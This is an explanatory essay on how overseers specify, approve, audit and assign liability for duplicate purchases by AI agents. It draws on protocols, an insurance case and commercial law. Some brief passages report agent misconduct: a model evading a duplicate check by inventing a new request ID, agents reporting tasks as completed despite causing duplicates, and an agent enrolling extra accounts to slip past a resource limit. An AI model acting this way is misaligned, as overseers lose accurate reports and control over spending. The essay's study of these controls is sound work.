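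Reading the agents' code might not settle the matter either. Many programs store nothing that clearly counts as a belief about what the shop intends, and their developers may disagree about which data should count. FIPA acknowledged that it had not solved the problem of testing whether an agent conforms to its formal model.

Some researchers replied by defining messages in terms of public facts. *Communication languages for multiagent systems* bases the meaning of an existing library of communicative acts on the agents' social state instead of their mental states. Work of this kind usually relies on commitments. If a shop accepts an order for a chair, it is committed to supplying the chair, whatever its software "believes". The commitment ends when the shop supplies the chair or the customer releases the shop from the commitment. Anyone with the messages and the rules can work out which commitments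 exist.

The rules then have to specify when a repeated message creates another commitment. Suppose the shop and its customers agree that each label creates at most one commitment.

| Time | What happens | Chairs the shop is committed to supply |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | The shop accepts an order with label A | 1 |
| 10:03 | The order with label A arrives again, and the shop repeats its acceptance | 1 |
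| 10:05 | The shop accepts an identical order with label B | 2 |

An auditor can check this count without asking what the agent intended, but the count may differ from what the manager wanted. If the agent sent the order with label B because it had forgotten the first order, the shop is still committed to two chairs and has followed the rules correctly.

When the agent accepts the manager's instruction, it can also make a public commitment, in this case to obtain one chair. An auditor can detect the extra chair by comparing that commitment with the shop's, provided the manager's instruction made clear how many chairs to order.

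## How should an overseer state what is to be done and how often?

An auditor can tell whether a chair is extra only if the overseer, the person who sets or approves what the agent does, made clear how many there should be. The instruction "Order a chair for each new starter" fits more than one number of chairs if the personnel department lists the same person twice, a starter inherits a chair from a predecessor, or the shop cancels an order.

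### What an instruction has to fix

The ways in which orders go wrong show what an instruction needs.

| What to fix | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| The description that decides success | The agent buys a chair for a starter who already has one |
| The number | Two chairs satisfy "a chair" as well as one does |
| What distinguishes one instance from the next | Two starters called Ana Silva get one chair between them |
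| The expiry | The agent resumes after six months and buys chairs for people who have left |
| What to do when the outcome is unknown | The agent orders again, and a delayed order brings a second chair |
| What counts as a new instruction | A reminder brings another chair |

With these points settled, the instruction might look like this:

```
Goal:         each new starter has one chair, at their desk or on order
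Starters:     people the personnel department adds to its list
              from January 1 to June 30, 2027
Number:       exactly one chair per starter, and at most 12 in total
Label:        the starter's employee number, sent with every attempt
If unclear:   resend only under the same label; if the shop accepts
              no labels, check its orders, then ask the office manager
Expiry:       send no orders after June 30, 2027
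New request:  only a new purchase number from the office manager
```

The goal accounts for the inherited chair, since a starter who already has one needs no order. The employee number distinguishes the two Ana Silvas, and it also links two entries for the same person if a clerk corrects a surname and adds the name again. But the shop may discard its record of a label long before June, so the harness has to keep its own list of the employee numbers it has handled.

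A cancelled order is harder to handle. If the shop cancels the chair for employee 4021, the goal is no longer met, but a replacement needs a new label, as it does with AWS's rented servers. Under this instruction, the agent has to ask the manager for that label. An overseer who doesn't want to be asked could allow one replacement for each cancellation the shop confirms, with a label such as 4021-2.

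### Were two plane strikes one occurrence?

A dispute over the insurance of the World Trade Center shows how much can depend on the unit of counting. In July 2001, the property company Silverstein Properties insured the complex with about two dozen insurers for about $3.5 billion "per occurrence". On September 11, terrorists destroyed the buildings by flying two hijacked planes into them. Silverstein and the others with an interest in the property could recover up to $3.5 billion if this was one occurrence, or up to $7 billion if it was two.

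By that day, only one insurer had issued a final policy, according to the appeals court's 2003 opinion (*345 F3d 154 World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company*, OpenJurist). The others had signed binders, which put insurance into force while the parties negotiate the full terms. The courts therefore had to work out what each insurer had agreed to.

Silverstein's broker had sent insurers a sample policy, the WilProp form, which defined an occurrence as all losses due to one cause or "one series of similar causes", whenever and wherever the losses happened. Another insurer, Travelers, had proposed its own form, which used the word "occurrence" without defining it. Travelers issued its final policy three days after the attack.

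The court ruled that three insurers had agreed to the WilProp form and that the attack was a single occurrence under it. They were responsible for $112 million, about 3% of the total, according to GlobeSt's *Jury Must Decide Occurrence Issue* (2003). The Travelers form did not define "occurrence", and the court found the word ambiguous, so a jury had to decide what the parties had meant by it.

In the first phase of the trial that followed, the jury decided which of the other insurers had agreed to the WilProp form. This took ten weeks of trial and more than two weeks of deliberation, according to *Second Circuit Affirms Trial Court in World Trade Center Suit* (2006), a notice from Simpson Thacher, the law firm that represented the insurer Swiss Re. Most of the insurers in that phase had agreed to the form, so they owed for one occurrence, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Insurance Coverage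 Observer* (2007).

In December 2004, a jury found that the attack was two occurrences under the other insurers' terms. The verdict applied to nine insurers, which had provided $1.1 billion of the $3.55 billion of insurance, according to a news report republished by the law firm Proskauer. Pasich (2005), in *An Analysis of the World Trade Center 'Two Occurrences' Decision*, wrote that the verdict was worth up to $1.1 billion to Silverstein. The appeals court upheld both outcomes in October 2006, and Claims Journal (2006) reported that Silverstein was entitled to about $4.6 billion in all, which is roughly the full $3.55 billion plus the nine insurers' share a second time.

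Every insurer faced the same two strikes, but the count depended on the unit each insurer had accepted, so nobody needed to settle how many acts the terrorists had performed. Where the contract left the unit undefined, a jury had to reconstruct it after the loss, when each side had a large financial reason to prefer one answer.

An office that allows its agent one purchase "per request" leaves a similar gap until somebody defines a request. Copying the WilProp definition wouldn't help much, because even a clear definition can use the wrong unit. "All orders with one cause" would count an order and its retry as one request, but it might also combine the orders for two people who start on the same day, since one round of hiring caused both.

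### Four ways to specify the same purchase

An overseer can name each operation, such as "purchase number 17" for the manager's chair. The overseer can instead describe the end state, such as "the office has 11 chairs", approve each order before the agent sends it, or cap total spending at $100 and let the agent decide within that limit.

The table shows how many $40 chairs the office would get in the four cases, assuming that the shop's order list is up to date and that each approval allows the agent to send one order. We also assume that the shop receives labels only in the top row and recognises them.

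| Way of specifying | 1. Retry | 2. Redelivery | 3. Second order | 4. Forgotten order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name each operation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| State the end state | 1 | 2, but a later check reveals the extra chair | 2 if somebody raises the target, otherwise 1 | 1 |
| Approve each order | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1, or 2 if the approver agrees again |
| Cap spending at $100 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *Chairs the principal wants* | *1* | *1* | *2* | *1* |

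Naming gives the right number in every case, but it takes work. An office that can't list its purchases in advance needs a rule for producing names, such as the employee numbers above.

An end state is useful because the agent doesn't need to remember what it has already done. Suppose the office has ten chairs and the manager wants one more, so the target is eleven. An agent that has forgotten that it ordered a chair can count ten in the office and one on order, and stop.

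The method can fail when somebody else changes the stock. If another department takes a chair while the new one is on its way, the agent counts ten and orders again, although it has already done what the manager asked. If the other department leaves a spare chair before the agent orders, the agent counts 11 and buys nothing. Both responses are right if the manager cares about the total, but wrong if the manager wanted one particular purchase. The manager can avoid this by making the target "one chair on order under purchase 17", but that amounts to naming the operation.

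A $100 cap on total spending stops a third $40 chair but allows any duplicate that keeps the total within the cap. A $50 cap would stop the second chair even when the manager wants it. A cap is a useful addition to the other methods because it limits how much an error can cost, but it doesn't indicate whether the manager wanted one purchase or two.

A spending cap may not limit how many things an agent acquires. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that is allowed one active worker program but enrols four free ones under four account names. It has spent nothing, so it hasn't broken any budget. Similarly, if a provider refunds a purchase but leaves the account working, the agent can use the refund to buy another. In Zhu and Wang's design, a refunded resource therefore counts toward the limit on the number of resources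 until there is reliable evidence that nobody can use it. An office could apply the same rule to chairs by waiting for proof that the shop has cancelled the delivery before ordering again.

### Does one approval cover a retry?

If the manager approves an order and the agent gets a timeout, the agent may need to know whether the approval still holds. Approval to buy one chair, however many attempts it takes, covers a retry, but approval to send one order doesn't. The broader approval is safe if every attempt carries the same key and the shop recognises it. Otherwise, the agent could buy two chairs.

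*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system that uses the narrower kind. The agent has no credentials for the services it wants to change. A trusted controller approves an exact action, including its target and details, and issues a signed permission backed by a single-use allowance. The agent presents this permission to a gateway, which checks that the request matches it, records in a shared store that the allowance has been used, and only then sends the request. The allowance stays used even if the agent never learns the outcome.

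To keep to the approved number, the gateway must treat a permission as used even when the order times out, because the order may have gone through or may still be on its way. If the gateway restored the permission after every timeout, an approval for one chair would permit two in those cases.

This rule leaves some work undone. In the table, the gateway has recorded the allowance as used in every row.

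| What happened next | Chairs on order | Can the agent send the order again? |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway failed to get a credential and sent nothing | 0 | No |
| The network lost the order | 0 | No |
| The shop took the order, but its reply was lost | 1 | No |
| The shop confirmed the order | 1 | No |

In the top two rows, the office has no chair and no usable approval. The gateway can query the service about the outcome, but this never resends the request or restores the allowance. Before anyone issues another permission, He and Yu require reliable evidence that the first request had no effect, protection against its arriving late, and a new approval. If the service can't supply that evidence, the outcome may stay unresolved indefinitely.

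He and Yu tested the rule with a simulated service and scripted requests. When 32 calls used the same permission at once, one took effect and the gateway rejected the other 31. In another test, the service made the change but returned an error. The gateway recorded the outcome as unknown and rejected a second call, even though that call had a new request ID. In Trofimov and Novikov's pilot, by contrast, a model got around a similar check by making up a new ID. KedgeFlow prevents this because the allowance is tied to the approval and the agent can't create another.

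KedgeFlow doesn't prevent every duplicate. If the network delivers the gateway's request twice, the receiving service still has to recognise the copy. If the office approves the same chair twice by mistake, it treats the approvals as separate allowances, so the agent can buy two. To prevent this, He and Yu rely on whoever issues the approvals.

Zhu and Wang's design reduces the harm from a mistaken second approval. It adds up everything the agent holds under all permissions that share an issuer, a controlling party and a policy version. If the policy allows one active server, a new permission doesn't allow a second. An exact repeat of an earlier proposal under the same operation key returns the original permission, while a changed proposal under that key fails. If a provider delivers a server late, the system quarantines it until a separate check allows the agent to use it. Quarantine stops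 the agent from using an extra server, but the office may still have to pay for it.

A permission's expiry date may not prevent purchases after that date. If the agent sends an order on June 30, the shop may not act on it until July 1. In KedgeFlow, a permission's expiry controls when the gateway may send a request, and cancelling the permission can't recall a request that the service has accepted. An overseer who wants no purchases after June 30 needs the shop to enforce the date, or has to set an earlier deadline for sending orders.

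Somebody also has to deal with the unresolved orders. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software that keeps records for long-running agents and follows a similar rule after a crash. It doesn't resend a request that it sent without receiving the result. It may look for a receipt if the service supports this, and it can mark the task as needing attention. An overseer who adopts single-use approvals should decide who will see these marks and how soon that person has to act, because otherwise a starter may be left without a chair.

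### What a payment mandate settles

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is a standard for purchases that agents make for people. It is built around mandates, which are digitally signed permissions. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate, which shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which shows the payment companies what the agent may pay. If the manager is present, they approve a specific basket and sign closed mandates for it. If the manager wants the agent to buy something later, they sign open mandates that set conditions, and the agent signs closed mandates when it has a basket that meets them.

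AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the conditions a person can set. They cover much of what an instruction needs.

| Part of the instruction | What a mandate can fix | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | The exact quantity in one basket | How to divide that quantity among several orders |
| Number of payments | How often the agent may pay, and a maximum number of times | Which starter each payment is for |
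| Total cost | A budget for repeated payments | Whether a payment within the budget is a duplicate |
| Expiry | A time after which the mandate is invalid | |
| Unknown outcome | No second purchase without a receipt rejecting the first | How long to wait for a receipt |
| New instruction | A newly signed mandate | Whether two mandates for identical chairs mean two chairs |

The quantity in a mandate is exact, so a basket with two chairs fails a mandate for one. A mandate for two chairs requires both in the same basket. AP2's developers say that a later version could allow several baskets, but that whoever adds this would have to consider how to prevent duplicate orders. The standard also recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and the open mandates in its example expire an hour after signing.

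"A chair for each new starter" is hard to express using the rule on repeated payments. Suppose the manager allows one payment a month, up to 12 times. This blocks a duplicate in the same week, but if two people start in January, the second gets no chair until February. The manager could allow payments on demand instead, but duplicates would then pass until the total reached 12.

The manager needs a condition allowing one chair per employee number. AP2 lets developers add conditions if they define the data and the method of checking. But any company that checks a mandate must reject it if it contains a condition the company doesn't recognise, so a shop that didn't recognise the employee-number condition would refuse the sale.

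AP2 handles reuse much as KedgeFlow does. An agent that has used an open mandate for one basket must not use it for another until it receives a receipt rejecting the first. If that receipt is lost, the agent still must not reuse the mandate. After a successful purchase, the agent's software stores the receipt and narrows the mandate, often ruling out any further use. This can prevent the agent from repeating an order it has forgotten, as long as ordinary code keeps the receipts outside the model's history.

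Enforcement is weaker in AP2 than in KedgeFlow. AP2's developers consider it infeasible to prevent prompt injection (instructions hidden in text the agent reads), so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. Yet the rule against using a mandate twice binds only the shopping agent. Payment companies may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. The documentation suggests having ordinary code check each mandate before the agent's key signs it. An office that relies on AP2 to prevent double purchases should find out whether its agent does this and whether its payment provider also checks mandates.

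Mandates also can't show whether the manager meant to sign twice. If the agent loses all record of its purchase and asks for a new mandate, the manager sees the request and can object. But if the manager has forgotten the first chair and signs again, the agent will buy a second one, and both purchases will have valid signatures.

### How much is worth writing down?

The time spent writing a complete instruction may cost more than the errors it prevents. Suppose one order in a hundred brings an unwanted $40 chair. The expected loss is 40 cents per order, so a manager who wants a single chair shouldn't spend ten minutes wording the order. But if an agent will make 500 payments of $10,000 and duplicates one in a hundred, the expected loss is $50,000, unless the office can recover the money.

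Detailed rules can also miss the case that matters. In the second phase of the World Trade Center trial, according to Insurance Times, Silverstein's lawyers argued that the insurance terms listed events that would count as one if they happened within 72 hours. The list was meant to settle how to count losses close together, but it left out terrorism, which destroyed the buildings. Someone writing rules about chairs will also overlook cases, such as a new employee who works in two offices and needs a chair in each.

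Extra conditions can also stop wanted purchases. Under AP2, each custom condition gives a shop another possible reason to refuse. An instruction with 20 clauses may also contain two that conflict, and the agent will then have to choose between them or stop.

Unlike an insurance policy, an agent can ask its overseer what was meant while the answer is still useful. AP2 provides for this at two points. Before the manager leaves an agent to shop alone, the agent must repeat back what it thinks it should buy, and the manager must approve it. Later, if the merchant can't tell whether a basket meets the conditions, it can return an error that brings the manager back to approve the purchase directly. The manager can therefore leave many unusual cases until they arise.

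Asking works only when somebody has a doubt, and a double delivery or a forgotten order gives an agent no reason for one. The manager should therefore settle the number, the label and the rule for unknown outcomes in advance. For the starter who works in two offices, the manager can wait for the agent to ask, since it will find two addresses for one employee number.

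## Who answers for an unwanted second act?

Even a careful instruction can't prevent every duplicate. Suppose a second $40 chair arrives and the shop won't take it back. We can ask who caused the second order, who is to blame and who has to pay, and the answers may differ. If the network copied the agent's message, the agent helped cause the second charge by sending that message. Perhaps nobody did anything wrong, but someone still has to bear the $40 loss.

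Up to five parties may share responsibility for an unwanted second act. The manager is the principal. A deployer, which may be the office itself or a company it hired, set up the purchasing agent and chose its tools. A developer trained the language model, a harness maker wrote the software around it, and the shop runs the service that takes orders.

### Does one sending make the sender the author of both charges?

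The philosopher Joel Feinberg noticed that we can describe an action so that it includes more or fewer of its consequences. *What is the accordion effect?* (Fockner, 2013) takes an example from him in which Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. We can say that Peter opened the door, that he startled Paul or that he killed Paul. Feinberg called this the accordion effect because the description stretches and shrinks like the instrument.

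Feinberg wanted to show that ordinary sentences about actions assign responsibility. "Peter killed Paul" contains a causal claim without using the word "cause". Fockner thinks this explains why Feinberg limited the effect to results that have their own verb, such as "kill" for causing a death. A sentence that uses "caused" has no hidden causal claim to find.

Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, drops that limit and holds that an agent causes whatever its actions cause. Since he thinks one act can have many descriptions, holding people responsible for results means pointing out that the act they performed had those results, without adding a new act.

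On this view, sending an order once makes the sender the author of both charges, even if the sender wanted only one. In one of Davidson's examples, a naval officer presses a button to call for a cup of tea, but the button fires a torpedo, so the officer sinks the *Bismarck*. If a wave had thrown the officer against the button, the ship would still have sunk, but the officer wouldn't have sunk it. To be the author of a result, a person must have meant to do something, such as press a button or send an order, but needn't have meant the result.

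It is harder to say who the sender is when software sends the order. Davidson restricts the accordion effect to agents. If Jones swings a bat and the ball breaks a window, we say that Jones broke the window, not that the bat did. A language model without intentions would be like the bat, and we would attribute its effects to the people who used it. On this view, the manager charged the card twice by asking for a chair, but the deployer also did so by switching the agent on.

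If the model does have intentions, it comes between the manager and the charges. Davidson considers a similar case, in which Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford. Jones didn't shoot Clifford, and people may disagree about whether Jones killed him. The network makes no decision when it copies a message, so when it redelivers one, the description of the act can still include the second charge.

The accordion effect also covers a wrongly suppressed order. The shop turned away the colleague's order by installing a filter that rejects repeats, although nobody there had heard of the colleague. In each case, the effect identifies several authors and gives no reason to choose among them. It also leaves open whether any of them did wrong.

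### Can a language model be to blame?

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot be morally responsible for anything. The argument has four premises:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that makes commitments, which means it can answer for its actions, justify them or disown them.
2. Such an agent needs states that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
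3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither such states nor this ability.

They are therefore not fit subjects for praise or blame. Keshet compares them to a thermometer that displays 22°C. The number means something only to the people who read it, so a wrong reading is a malfunction, not a mistake.

The title refers to how models produce text. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to different actions. If an agent reorders the chair in one run and asks the manager in another, Keshet attributes the difference to chance rather than to a different choice by the agent.

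That is a good reply to anyone who thinks randomness makes a model free, but it does little to support the fourth premise. Keshet would still deny that the model was responsible if the software removed the randomness by always picking the most probable token. Keshet's argument depends on the claim that nothing means anything to the model.

Keshet supports that claim partly with a description of training that no longer fits many models. According to Keshet, models learn to predict the next token in text written by people, and training involves no sampling. This describes the early stage of training. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a later stage in which models are rewarded for correct answers to math and coding problems, which requires them to generate their own attempts. A model learns to abandon dead ends and try alternatives, so it may check an order list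 because checking has led to success, and not just because people write about checking.

This undermines the claim that models only reproduce patterns in human text, but it doesn't show that anything means something to them. A chess program can also learn from winning, and few people would blame it for a bad move.

Keshet accepts that an action can be free even if earlier events caused it, as long as the agent responds to reasons, but denies that models do. However, the agents that Li tested made fewer duplicates when their instructions asked for each action to happen exactly once, which is some evidence that models do respond to reasons. Keshet would call this a simulation of responding to reasons, but offers no test to distinguish the two.

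The forgotten order gives Keshet's view better support. An agent that has lost the record of its purchase can't answer for it. We sometimes blame people for forgetting, because they could have written a note. But an agent can usually keep only the records that somebody else arranged for it to keep, so it makes more sense to blame whoever arranged them.

Keshet's conclusion is plausible for today's purchasing agents, although the argument doesn't prove it. Even if it is right, people and organisations can still be to blame. Keshet leaves responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions but doesn't divide it among them. One way to do so is by what each party controls.

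| Party | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Principal | State how many chairs to buy, and make clear when a message is a new request |
| Deployer | Give each purchase a number, keep a list of purchases outside the model's history, and follow up unresolved orders |
| Harness maker | Send the same key with every retry, and log every attempt |
| Model developer | Train the model to reuse keys and report unknown outcomes, and warn customers about known failures |
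| Service | Accept keys, publish how long it keeps them, and log what it receives |

A party that neglects one of these duties may be to blame for a duplicate that results. If everyone has fulfilled their duties and a duplicate still occurs, there may be nobody to blame, and the parties have to decide on other grounds who pays.

### A duplicate payment under American law

Section 4A-205 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of model laws that U.S. states enact, has a rule for duplicate bank transfers. Article 4A covers instructions to a bank to pay somebody, such as wire transfers, but not card payments.

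According to the official comments printed with the section in the South Carolina Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (1995), a bank that receives the same order twice "may have no way of knowing" whether the second is a duplicate. So the customer must normally pay for both and try to recover the extra money from whoever received it.

The section makes an exception if the customer and the bank have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. The comments suggest giving each order a number that applies to no other order, which the bank records and checks. In plainer words than those of the New York State Senate's *Erroneous Payment Orders* (2014), the rule is:

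```
the customer need not pay for the duplicate if
    1. the customer sent it under an agreed procedure
       for detecting errors, and
    2. the customer proves that it followed the procedure, and
    3. the customer proves that the bank would have detected
       the duplicate if the bank had followed it too
```

Suppose the office owes a supplier $10,000 for invoice 17. On March 1, its agent orders the payment, gets a timeout and orders it again. The bank carries out both orders.

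| What happened | What the office owes the bank | Who must recover $10,000 from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| The office and the bank had agreed on no procedure | $20,000 | The office |
| Both orders carried number 17, and the bank didn't check | $10,000 | The bank |
| Both orders carried number 17, but the office can't prove it | $20,000 | The office |
| The agent gave the retry number 18 | $20,000 | The office |

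In the last row, the bank would have missed the duplicate even if it had checked, so the office can't meet the third condition. If an agent makes up a new key for a retry, its principal can therefore lose this legal protection as well as the technical one.

Once the bank reports the payments, the office must also take ordinary care to find the error and tell the bank within a reasonable time, which can't exceed ninety days. Suppose the bank failed to check the numbers and reported both payments on March 2, but the office said nothing until July, and the supplier went bankrupt in June. If the bank proves that it could have recovered the money after a timely warning, the office owes it that loss, up to $10,000. If the supplier was already bankrupt on March 3 and had nothing left to recover, the office owes nothing for the delay.

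The comments explain the exception by the last clear chance. The customer may have been careless in sending a duplicate, but the bank had the last good opportunity to stop it and had agreed to check for duplicates. The bank and its customer can agree to change the rule.

A neighbouring section, 4A-206, treats an outside communication system that carries orders to the bank as the sender's agent, unless the system belongs to the Federal Reserve Banks. In the official example, a clearing house turns a bank's order for $100,000 into one for $1,000,000, and the bank that sent the order is bound by the larger figure. By the same reasoning, the office would probably be responsible if such a system duplicated its order, unless its bank ignored an agreed check. The case for holding the office responsible is stronger when its own harness sends the repeat.

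Section 4A-205 covers payments that are duplicated, too large, or sent to the wrong person, but not wanted payments that the bank discards. If the agent reuses number 17 for a different invoice and the bank rejects the order as a repeat, the office cannot rely on this section to recover the late fee.

### Who answers for a purchasing agent's order?

For purchases, many American states have adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999). It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts or answers transactions without a person's review. The official comments call such a program a tool and hold its user generally responsible for the results. They add that artificial intelligence might one day produce autonomous agents, and leave courts to adapt the definition.

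The Act gives more relief for people's mistakes than for software's. Suppose the manager accidentally orders a chair twice on the shop's website. The manager can undo the second purchase if the site gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The manager must also tell the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the chair, and not have used it. The manager does not have this right if the site showed a confirmation screen. The Arizona Legislature's *Effect of change or error* contains the same rule.

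If the office's agent orders the second chair, this right doesn't apply, because the comments class the mistake as a system error. Unless the parties had agreed on a security procedure, the office has to rely on the general law of mistake. Under the Act, a party that followed such a procedure can avoid an error if the other party didn't follow it and would have detected the error by doing so, much as in section 4A-205.

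In 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that has legal force only where a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. According to the accompanying guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), attribution identifies the person behind an action but doesn't settle who is liable.

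Some lawyers doubt that a user's intention extends so far. *Agentic commerce*, an article by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm don't show enough intent for a contractual promise. "Keep the office well furnished" might be one such instruction. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule about the user's state of mind, but left the matter to judges.

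The Model Law also includes an optional article on unexpected actions. It prevents the shop from relying on the second order if two conditions hold:

- the office could not reasonably have expected its agent to place the order, and
- the shop knew, or should have known, that the office didn't expect it.

Two orders for one chair each would rarely alert a shop, since customers often buy two chairs. Two orders with the same key should alert it, as should dozens of identical orders within a few minutes. But the office may find it difficult to show that it couldn't have expected the repeat, and that claim weakens as researchers publish more about agents that reorder after a timeout. The office might have a stronger case after a redelivery, since the guide includes transmission errors and the agent had no sign that anything had gone wrong.

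Companies can also settle this by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms for the European Law Institute, which had not approved the May 2026 version. A shop and its customer could already agree that all orders with the same purchase number count as one purchase.

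### Does it help to know which AI acted?

These laws assume that we can trace an order to somebody. Arbel and colleagues begin with an imagined case in which we can't. A homeowner lets an AI improve a slow internet connection. The AI makes 17 copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Months later, the FBI reports that the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one decided to use that connection.

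Arbel and colleagues distinguish two ways of identifying an AI. Thin identity connects each of the AI's actions to a human principal, so that the law can hold that person accountable. Thick identity picks out a lasting agent with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the agent itself. They think we need both, because people can't supervise every decision an agent makes. By comparison, they say, it would be perverse if the law could punish only Walmart for an employee's murderous rampage.

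One proposal is a new kind of company, the A-corp, which people would own and AIs would run. It could hold money, make contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate identifying the company. The AIs in charge would need the company's money for their goals, so they would have a reason to avoid fines and to keep out AIs with other aims. This argument doesn't require AIs to be conscious or blameworthy, so it is compatible with Keshet's conclusion.

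A certificate would show the shop which A-corp had ordered the chair and, through it, who owned the company, but not how many chairs the owners wanted. An A-corp's retry, its wanted second order and its forgotten order would all carry the same certificate. Counting the AIs doesn't help either, because two copies of an agent can act on one operation if they each order the chair on a shared list, and one agent can carry out two operations by buying chairs for both the manager and the colleague.

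The AIs in charge of an A-corp could give a subordinate permission to buy one chair. That would settle how many chairs the subordinate may buy, but only because the AIs specified the number in the permission.

The threat of a fine also affects some duplicates more than others. It gives an A-corp a reason to keep better records and choose shops that accept keys. It can't deter an agent from repeating an order it has forgotten, because the agent doesn't know the order is a repeat, and it can't stop a network from copying messages.

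### Who should bear the loss?

The simplest rule makes the principal pay for whatever the agent orders. Under it, the shop doesn't have to investigate, and the office pays because it chose to use an agent and benefits from it. The objection is that the office often can't prevent the duplicate. Li found that the tool contract often determines whether one occurs, and Liu and colleagues point out that preventing duplicates requires a service that can recognise repeats. A shop that never pays for duplicates has less reason to provide such a service.

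The office may be able to recover its loss from the deployer or the harness maker, and UNCITRAL's law leaves such claims intact. But a small office may have had to accept a contract that excludes them.

The loss could instead fall on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost, which gives each party a reason to take the precautions that cost it least. But working out who that was may cost far more than $40. The rule can also encourage shops to reject wanted orders if it covers only duplicates. Suppose a shop receives 100 orders that look like repeats, but only 30 are and the other 70 are wanted. Each duplicate costs $10 to collect and refund, and each missing chair costs a customer $15 in delays. If the shop answers only for duplicates, filling all the orders costs it $300. Discarding them all costs it nothing in compensation, although its customers lose $1,050. Unless the lost sales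 are worth more than $300 to the shop, it will discard the orders. A shop that has to answer for duplicates should therefore also answer for wanted orders that its filter rejects.

Section 4A-205 combines the two approaches. The customer bears the loss unless the bank neglected a check it had agreed to make. This rule avoids an open-ended inquiry into what each party could have done, and still gives the bank a reason to check. The table applies the same idea to the chair, assuming that the shop has agreed to accept keys. The table is a proposal, not a summary of the law.

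| Case | What caused the result | Who may be to blame | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Retry | The agent ordered again after a timeout | The harness maker if the harness lost the key, the developer if the model replaced a valid key, or the shop if it ignored the key | The shop if it ignored the key, otherwise the principal |
| 2. Redelivery | The network copied the order and the shop filled both | The deployer if the order had no key, or the shop if it ignored the key | The shop if it ignored the key, otherwise the principal |
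| 3. Second order | Two people each wanted a chair | Nobody | The principal, for two wanted chairs |
| 4. Forgotten order | The agent lost its record and decided again | The deployer if it kept no other record of the purchase | The principal |
| Wrongly suppressed order | The shop's filter rejected the order, or the agent reused an old key | The shop if its filter ignored a new key, otherwise the deployer or harness maker if it assigned the wrong key | The shop if its filter ignored a new key, otherwise the principal |

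Where the principal pays first, it should be able to claim the money back from a deployer, harness maker or developer that broke its contract. The developer will seldom be the party that can most easily prevent a duplicate, because a harness can set the key without relying on the model. A developer that had promised to handle keys reliably would have a weaker defence.

### What records would settle a dispute?

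To apply the table, somebody has to find out which case occurred. They can usually do this by using the shop's log together with the office's records. The log alone isn't enough, because it contains two orders in every case except when one was suppressed.

| Purchases the manager approved | Orders in the harness's log | Orders in the shop's log | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, the second after a timeout | 2 | Retry |
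| 1 | 1 | 2 | Redelivery |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Second order |
| 1 | 2, the second after a confirmation | 2 | Forgotten order |

The manager, not the agent, has to approve purchases. If the agent could approve its own, an order it repeated because it had forgotten the first would look like an intended second order. The network client's log is also necessary, because a client that silently resends a request leaves the same traces in the other logs as redelivery. Each log should include the keys, which show whether the harness, the model or the shop made the error. The agent's final report is a poor substitute for these logs, since Li found that agents usually reported a task as completed even when they had caused a duplicate.

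These records belong to different companies, which may not want to share them. UNCITRAL's guide gives operation logs as an example of information that laws may require parties to disclose. It also warns that an outside provider's information may be unavailable or protected. An office should therefore obtain a right to see the logs when it signs the contract.

Making each side prove part of what happened can encourage both to keep records. Under section 4A-205, the customer has to prove that it followed the procedure, and the bank has to prove that a late warning cost it money. Each loses its claim without evidence. A contract for purchasing agents could likewise require the office to prove which key it sent and the shop to prove what it did when the key arrived.
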